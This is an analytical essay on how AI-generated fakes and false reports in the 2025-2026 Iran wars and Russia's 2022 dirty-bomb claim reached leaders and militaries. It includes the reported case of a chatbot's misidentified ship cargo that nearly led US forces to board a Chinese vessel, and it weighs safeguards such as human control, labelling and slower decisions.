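Iranian officials and state-linked media posted some of the AI-generated content. The *Tehran Times* shared a fake satellite image that exaggerated real damage to an American naval base in Bahrain. Google's detection tool showed that the image had been made or edited with Google's AI. In the 2025 study, 90% of the AI-generated content supported Iran, usually by making its attacks look more successful. Israel's supporters also used AI, and the Carnegie Endowment describes synthetic videos of pro-Israel protests in Tehran.

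In 2026, Netanyahu's official account posted a video in which he seemed to speak Farsi and urged Iranians to "finish the job" of overthrowing their government. The image was real but the voice was AI-generated, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*. Because he has used a synthetic voice for a real message, he would find it harder to disown a forged Farsi message just by proving that the voice was AI-generated.

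### Trump and the burning aircraft carrier

The clearest case of a fake reaching a leader in either war involved the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that four ballistic missiles had hit it. On 1 March 2026, US Central Command replied that the missiles had not come close, Euronews reports. Videos that appeared to show the ship burning spread anyway. Duke (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire*, traced one to the video game *Arma 3* and found that it had already accompanied a similar false claim in June 2025.

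On 16 March, Trump said he had seen the carrier on fire and asked a general about it, saying, "It looks like it's burning down" (Ingle, 2026, *Trump calls out Iran for 'spreading misinformation' with AI videos*). The general said it was not. Stone (2026), in *Trump fooled by fake AI video*, thought this raised serious questions about what the president believed on social media.

Trump called the video AI-generated, but he did not identify it, so it could have been game footage. He also did not say when he saw it. If he saw it after 1 March, he had missed or forgotten his own military's denial. Either way, the fake reached a president with authority over nuclear weapons, and he took it seriously enough to ask about it. One call to someone who knew the ship's location resolved the question. He did not mention giving or considering any order because of the video.

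Trump then directed his threats at American journalists rather than Iran. In a post on 15 March, he said media outlets responsible for the carrier story should face treason charges, and he praised the head of the Federal Communications Commission for examining broadcasters' licences. Iranian state media had claimed the carrier was hit, but few Western outlets had repeated the claim.

Trump's correction also went too far. He wrote that Iran had not shot at the carrier, although Central Command's denial implied that Iran had fired missiles and missed. He said Iran's explosive "kamikaze boats" did not exist, but Reuters had verified images from the Iraqi port of Basra that appeared to show such boats attacking two fuel tankers and killing at least one crew member, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* (2026). In the same post, he rejected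 a report of damage to five American refuelling aircraft but conceded that one was out of service.

This is the liar's dividend in wartime, since voters will not ask a president to avenge a loss they think is fake. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Tuquero that the White House seemed increasingly determined to link any setback to Iranian disinformation. The losses still became public. In November, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that Iran had struck at least 31 American military and diplomatic sites, according to *Trump drops 'absolutely sickening' AI troop video* (Willis, 2026). Trump posted an AI-generated video of American soldiers praying on a runway the same day.

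Other public figures repeated false footage with no visible effect on the war. The governor of Texas reposted video-game footage as real combat and then deleted it, according to TechBriefly's *U.S.-Iran conflict sees record-breaking deepfake content* (2026). IWPR, which trains and supports journalists in conflict zones, published an account from researchers who warned Israeli public figures that they were spreading posts from hostile networks. Some of those figures kept spreading the posts because they hurt their opponents at home, not to demand a harder war.

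### Real events that people dismissed as AI

On the first day of the 2026 war, American strikes hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian authorities said about 170 people died, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how some Iranian opposition accounts abroad immediately claimed that a genuine photograph of the children's graves was AI-generated. Iran's embassy in Austria had made such denials easier by posting an AI-generated image of a child's bloodstained backpack.

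The deaths of schoolchildren could add to the belligerence cost an American president faces for having started the war. Doubt about the photograph might reduce that cost, but nobody has measured how many Americans doubted it.

In June 2025, after decades of official lies, some Iranians assumed that their government was inventing or exaggerating the civilian deaths. People who think an atrocity is propaganda have little reason to demand revenge for it, so a government's reputation for lying might lower its inaction cost. Disbelief can also get people killed. Many Iranians did not know whether to trust Israeli warnings to leave parts of Tehran, and fake emergency alerts circulated alongside the real ones.

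Rumours that Netanyahu had died spread in March 2026, but they did not stop Israel from fighting. He posted a video of himself joking about the rumours to prove he was alive, and people called it a fake. NewsGuard's *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* cites a detection company that found no sign of AI in the video. Brookings notes that Grok had also labelled videos of him as deepfakes.

### Opinion polls and the end of the fighting

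Polls found that Americans opposed the 2026 war, and in November the Republicans lost control of Congress in a landslide that many observers attributed partly to the war's unpopularity and economic effects. If fake videos of burning American ships had made many Americans want revenge, support for the war should have risen. But high fuel prices and real casualties could have outweighed such an effect, and no poll seems to compare people who saw the fakes with similar people who did not.

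Brookings suggests that Iran wanted to wear down support for the war by exaggerating American and Israeli losses until Trump gave up. Support did fall in the polls, but it would probably have fallen without any fakes.

All three governments claimed success when the 2025 war ended. Trump had a harder time presenting the 2026 memorandum that way. Iran agreed to dilute its highly enriched uranium, but he waived sanctions and let it sell oil freely, which AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) calls a major concession. Three months earlier he had written that Iran was "being annihilated by the day" and won battles only through AI. Supporters who believed him might have wondered why he needed to concede anything. Trump's allies still praised the deal, while Democrats criticised it and Israelis reacted with hostility, according to The Week's *Strategic success or failure?* (2026).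 Whatever political damage his earlier boasts did, they did not stop him from signing. Iran did not need invented victories to justify the deal at home, because it could point to its real blockade of the strait and its renewed oil sales.

### What the missing evidence can prove

Most of these fakes appeared after the two wars had begun, so they cannot have caused the first attacks. The April 2026 ceasefire came just after a month in which two-fifths of the fact-checks by EDMO's members were about the war. A ceasefire is therefore possible even when synthetic media is circulating widely, though the fakes could have delayed this one.

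Smaller effects are much harder to rule out, because the governments' deliberations remain secret. The public knows about Trump's call to the general only because he chose to mention it. Suppose someone initially thought there was a 30% chance that a fake had changed an important decision, and that such an effect would have had a one in five chance of becoming public by now. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate only to

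(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) = 26%

If the effect were dramatic enough to have a 90% chance of becoming public, the same lack of evidence would lower the estimate to about 4%. The lack of evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that a viral video led directly to a major attack, but not to doubt that one affected the choice of a target or delayed a concession by a day.

The comparison with South Asia is also limited because Iran has no nuclear weapons. Slovic and McDermott (2026) warn in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the war increased the risk of nuclear use, but their concern is Trump's psychology. Neither Trump nor Netanyahu had to fear that Iran would launch a nuclear attack while they checked a report. Trump could ask about a burning ship and wait for the answer. An Indian or Pakistani leader who saw a convincing video of a missile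 launch might have less than seven minutes before the missile arrived.

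## False reports that reached officials directly

Trump learned that the report of a burning aircraft carrier was false by asking a general who could find out where the ship was. This kind of check is a weaker safeguard when the false report comes from another country's defence minister or from inside the government. Both have happened since 2022, and the public had not demanded anything beforehand in either case.

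### Russia's "dirty bomb" claim

On 23 October 2022, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, telephoned four NATO defence ministers and told them that Ukraine was preparing to use a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives and does not cause a nuclear explosion. Russian state media said the same day that Ukraine planned to set off the bomb and then accuse Russia of using a nuclear weapon.

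*Six Days in October*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, reconstructs the week that followed. Western governments were already nervous because they had intercepted conversations within the Russian military about using nuclear weapons. Ukraine's advance in the south was also threatening to trap about 25,000 Russian troops on the west bank of the Dnipro River.

| October 2022 | Russia | Other governments |
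|---|---|---|
| 23 | Shoigu telephones the American, British, French and Turkish defence ministers | The United States, Britain and France call the claim "transparently false" |
| 24 | The chief of the general staff telephones his American and British counterparts; another general says Russian forces are preparing to operate in radioactive conditions | NATO's secretary general warns that Russia may be preparing an attack that it would blame on Ukraine |
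| 25 | Officials repeat the claim and call the Western response "far from serious" | President Joe Biden says using a tactical nuclear weapon would be an "incredibly serious mistake" |
| 26 | Putin repeats the claim and oversees an annual nuclear exercise; Shoigu telephones his Indian and Chinese counterparts | India's defence minister tells Shoigu that neither side should use nuclear or radiological weapons |
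| 27 | Putin repeats the claim but says Russia has no political or military reason to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine | The US defence secretary warns of a "very significant response" to nuclear use |
| 28 | A diplomat at the United Nations gives Russia's last explicit warning | |

The published evidence was poor. Russian officials illustrated the claim with photographs, and Slovenia's government recognised one as a 2010 picture from its own radioactive waste agency, showing old smoke detectors in plastic bags. Ukraine invited inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who visited three sites. On 3 November the agency said it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activities or materials.

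By then Russia had stopped making the claim, and the three Western governments had rejected it eleven days earlier without needing the inspectors' findings. The inspections were more useful to governments such as India's and China's, which had heard the accusation from Shoigu and had less reason to trust Washington's word that it was false.

Polina Sinovets argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in March 2026 that the campaign risked a war between NATO and Russia. According to the summary in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026), she argued that Putin wanted to justify a possible Russian use of a tactical nuclear weapon in advance, and so frighten Ukraine and its allies into letting his troops get back across the Dnipro.

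CSIS is less sure what Russia wanted. It lists five possible explanations, several of which could be true together: a pretext for nuclear use, a veiled threat, a sincere fear, an attempt to rally Russians behind the war, and a distraction from something else. It considers the pretext and the sincere fear among the better supported, while the veiled threat fits the evidence less well because Russia made no clear demand and American officials saw no unusual movement of its nuclear forces. CSIS therefore agrees that Sinovets could be right about the pretext but doubts that Russia meant to intimidate.

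The timing supports both views. The warnings began just as Russian troops started to withdraw across the river, when a threat would have been most useful. But they ended on 28 October, and the last troops did not leave the city of Kherson until 9 November. A bluff meant to protect the crossing should have lasted until everyone was across, unless Putin thought Ukraine's allies had already understood him. A wider war would also have required Russia to use a nuclear weapon or stage an attack, and nobody outside the Kremlin knows how close it came to doing either.

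According to Drollette, Sinovets includes deepfakes among the methods Putin used, but CSIS describes telephone calls, a letter, a briefing and speeches, and mentions no synthetic media. The Slovenian photograph was an old image reused in the same way as recycled footage. Even if deepfakes also circulated, the American, British and French governments heard the claim from Shoigu himself.

A false claim of escalation can be dangerous even if none of its targets believe it. Western officials did not believe Russia's claim that Ukraine was building a dirty bomb, but it alarmed them because they could not work out why Russia was making it. One explanation was that Russia was about to use a nuclear weapon. On 25 October Biden said publicly that he did not know whether Russia was planning to stage an attack.

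Russia's leaders may themselves have been deceived. If they sincerely feared a dirty bomb, their own intelligence services had given them a false report, and an American show of strength would have seemed to confirm it. CSIS praises the Biden administration for relying almost entirely on public statements and private diplomacy. The administration also encouraged India and China to oppose nuclear use openly. American officials later said this helped deter Putin, but they had an interest in crediting their own diplomacy, and it is uncertain whether he was considering nuclear use.

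### A chatbot's report about a Chinese ship

In the second case, the false information came from a chatbot's mistake rather than a deliberate lie. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

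The false report began when an analyst at Special Operations Command, who had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, asked a chatbot about it. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) says it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one built for the government. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

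The second step, putting the chatbot's answer into the usual format, may have done as much harm as the first. It made the answer look like the work of trained people who had compared several sources, whereas a commander reading it on a chatbot's screen would have known what it was. In India in May 2025, television channels similarly made anonymous posts about Karachi look like independent confirmation.

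Commanders believed the report and prepared to intercept the ship. In the passages of CNN's story quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of those two and a third person said that military aircraft were in the air.

Shortly before the planned boarding, officials took a closer look at the report, found that the analyst had used AI, and discovered the error. They called off the operation and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. CNN could not determine the actual cargo. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify the ship's destination. Iran is an obvious guess, but it is unconfirmed.

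Nearly everything known about the incident comes from four unnamed people who spoke to CNN. Other outlets repeated the story without confirming it, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate, but IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that their letter relied on public reports and did not establish what had happened. Because several sources agree, forces probably did prepare to board. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one person's opinion. The Maritime Executive's more cautious judgement, that a boarding would cause a serious diplomatic incident, is probably better, since China would still have had to decide how to respond.

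CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before. The senators' letter mentions public reports that an AI targeting system used outdated geographical data in an American strike on Minab, the Iranian city where a strike hit a primary school. If those reports are right, bad data did more harm there than in the ship case because nobody caught the mistake in time.

The intelligence report fits the definition of synthetic media because AI produced both its false finding and its final form. But nobody meant to deceive anyone, so a search for forgers or foreign propaganda would have missed it.

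### When public opinion could have mattered

Audience costs did not help start either case, because no leader acted on the false report to keep an earlier threat or promise. There was no inaction cost either, because Western publics were not demanding a response to a Ukrainian dirty bomb. The report about the ship circulated only inside the military, where officials only had to see it, believe it and begin to act.

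Secrecy also made the boarding easy to cancel, because the aircraft could turn back without voters finding out. In Fearon's terms, the audience cost of backing down was still close to zero, however far the preparations had gone.

A boarding would have changed this within hours. China's government would have learned of it from the crew, and footage of armed Americans on the deck of a Chinese ship could have reached the Chinese public soon after. Beijing would then have faced an inaction cost over a real event. Angry words might have been enough at first, since Weiss and Dafoe found approval of bluster in China, but they would have been less likely to satisfy people if anyone had died.

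Suppose Trump had announced that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts, and the boarding party had then found something harmless. Dropping a threat because of new information can make a president more popular, but here the new information would have been that his own military had believed a chatbot. Voters would probably have seen that as incompetence. The administration would therefore have had a reason to insist that the parts were hidden or that the crew had thrown them overboard, and to hold the ship while it searched.

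The United States had a similar dispute in 1993, when it publicly accused the Chinese cargo ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The dispute lasted weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found no such chemicals. Washington still refused to apologise. Both governments had taken a public position by then, and each would have looked weak if it had backed down.

The 2026 incident became public only after the danger had passed. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that CNN published its story six days before China's president, Xi Jinping, was due to arrive in Washington. The timing was awkward, but Chinese nationalists had much less to be angry about than if the boarding had taken place.

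The dirty bomb claim came closer to creating audience costs, because Western leaders answered it in public. Biden and his defence secretary warned Russia against nuclear use but kept the warnings vague, as Snyder and Borghard would expect. If radioactive material had then escaped in Ukraine, from a staged attack or an accident at a power station, some voters would have expected them to act on those warnings before anyone knew the cause.

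Russian officials also took a risk by telling their own public that Ukraine was about to commit nuclear terrorism. They then stopped talking about it with the same urgency, and there is no sign that Russians punished them for doing nothing. A government that controls the news can drop a threat it invented more easily than a real one. The Kremlin could have told anyone who asked that exposing the plot had prevented it, and Russian broadcasters were unlikely to press the question.

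### Which of the warnings have come true

Herbert Lin argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* that language models let many more people corrupt the information governments depend on, because they take little expertise to use and produce enormous volumes of new text and, increasingly, images and video. According to an extract in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), plausible false leads then overload analysts, who have to treat each one as potentially important, while leaders have less time to decide and fall back on their biases. In the Bulletin article, Lin imagines three crises, one over Taiwan, one between the United States and North Korea, and one in Europe set off by a NATO exercise.

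The known cases do not support Lin's further claim that synthetic content often has more impact than traditional intelligence on early assessments and crisis briefings. The false report about the ship was influential because its readers mistook it for traditional intelligence, and officials stopped the operation once they learned where the report had come from.

Erin Dumbacher is more concerned with warning systems. QOSHE's *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), an extract from her December 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, recalls the night in 1983 when a Soviet system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false. Dumbacher fears that a deepfake could convince a leader that a first strike had begun, or that an AI-supported intelligence platform could falsely report a mobilisation or a dirty bomb attack. Two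 of the essay's real examples, the forged videos of Zelenskyy and Putin, did not involve warning systems. Her fear about intelligence platforms was more prescient, because an AI tool raised a false nuclear alarm in the US military a few months later.

*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), published two weeks after CNN's story, argues that current systems are dangerous enough because they could amplify the blind spots in human thinking, speed up a spiral of escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. There is experimental evidence for the first of these. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the answers, and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". An analyst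 who forwards a chatbot's conclusion without noticing that it is false makes much the same mistake, although the people in the research were not intelligence officers in a war.

The table compares the main steps in these warnings with what has happened.

| Step | Record |
|---|---|
| A fake reaches a leader or minister of a nuclear-armed state, who takes it seriously | Happened in 2016 (Asif) and 2026 (Trump) |
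| A false accusation makes governments fear that nuclear use is coming | Happened in October 2022, with no clear role for AI |
| An AI error enters an official intelligence report | Reported in 2026, on the word of unnamed sources |
| Armed forces prepare to act on that error | Reported in 2026, on the word of unnamed sources |
| A flood of synthetic content leads analysts to misjudge a nuclear crisis | Hypothetical |
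| A deepfake or an AI system convinces a leader that a nuclear attack has begun | Hypothetical; the 1983 false alarm did not involve AI of this kind |
| A government uses nuclear weapons because of false content | Hypothetical |

Only the early steps therefore have real examples. In each case, somebody checked the claim or the target did not believe it, which is partly reassuring. But the examples come from different crises and involve different people and kinds of falsehood. Nobody has seen a single false report pass through several of the later steps, so the chance that one would is unknown.

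AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* attributes the danger to people. The ship incident fits this view because people made every decision in it. An analyst chose to send the report, and commanders then decided to act on it.

### The case for slower decisions

This makes human control, the most common safeguard, look insufficient. The American government has said that a human will remain "in the loop" for any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi both declared that humans should control that decision. But a human with false information and ten minutes to decide may still make the same choice as a faulty machine. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in conventional sensors and intelligence systems, outside the nuclear command system, can give leaders false confidence in what they know,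 and it recommends that governments examine all of these systems too.

Dumbacher recommends that humans keep control of nuclear early warning until engineers have solved problems such as hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements. That would protect against a false alarm like the one in 1983, but it would not have covered an ordinary analyst asking about a cargo ship. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) proposes five principles for using AI anywhere in the nuclear enterprise, from maintenance to command. Lin sees benefits in uses such as predicting equipment failures, but argues that some risks come from the nature of machine learning, so better engineering may not remove all of them.

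The senators want standards that keep every AI-generated error out of the intelligence that agencies distribute, especially when it might lead to action against a nuclear-armed adversary. No standard can guarantee that, since human analysts make mistakes too. A label would be more practical. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of the errors in reports they read carefully, but approves half of all reports without a careful reading because they look routine. That reviewer catches only 35% of errors overall. If reports were labeled at the top when a chatbot had identified the cargo, the reviewer would know which ones to read carefully and which claim to check first.

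In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, released a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Officials argue that the United States must not fall behind if it may one day have to fight China. This is a serious argument in a battle, where the slower side may lose its ships. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the Pentagon also has principles requiring reliable and traceable AI, but that different organisations use different systems and no single standard exists for checking the output.

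Whether to wait depends on what waiting costs. Let p be the probability that a report is true, D the cost of a delay if it is true, and W the cost of acting on it if it is false. If a delay is long enough to settle the question, waiting is better when

pD < (1 − p)W

Even if a report has a 90% chance of being true, it is worth checking as long as acting wrongly would do more than nine times as much harm as waiting. The case of the Chinese ship easily meets that condition. A cargo ship travelling at 14 knots covers about 340 nautical miles in a day, and the US military could have followed it while someone rechecked the manifest. A mistaken boarding would have meant a confrontation with a nuclear power.

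A warning of incoming missiles is much harder to handle, because D could include the loss of the weapons a country needs to retaliate. Governments can reduce that loss in advance by hiding or protecting some of their forces, so that a leader who waits can still respond. In 2019, Pakistan's leaders waited until daylight, when they could see what India had bombed. A declaration by Nobel laureates, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, calls on nuclear states to allow more time to judge whether information is reliable. It also calls for a "two-person rule" requiring at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. The rule works best when those people have different sources, because a second person adds little if both are reading the same false report.

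CSIS recommends preparing for ambiguous signals with a planning group that covers crises short of nuclear use. During a crisis, it advises avoiding alerts and bomber patrols that a frightened opponent could misread, remembering that the opponent may be sincerely mistaken, and asking influential third countries for help early.

Publicity makes this harder because it raises D, the inaction cost. Once a leader has publicly accused another country, every hour spent checking can look like hesitation, so D grows while the inspectors work. A government that wants time to verify a report should therefore say as little as possible about it until it has finished.
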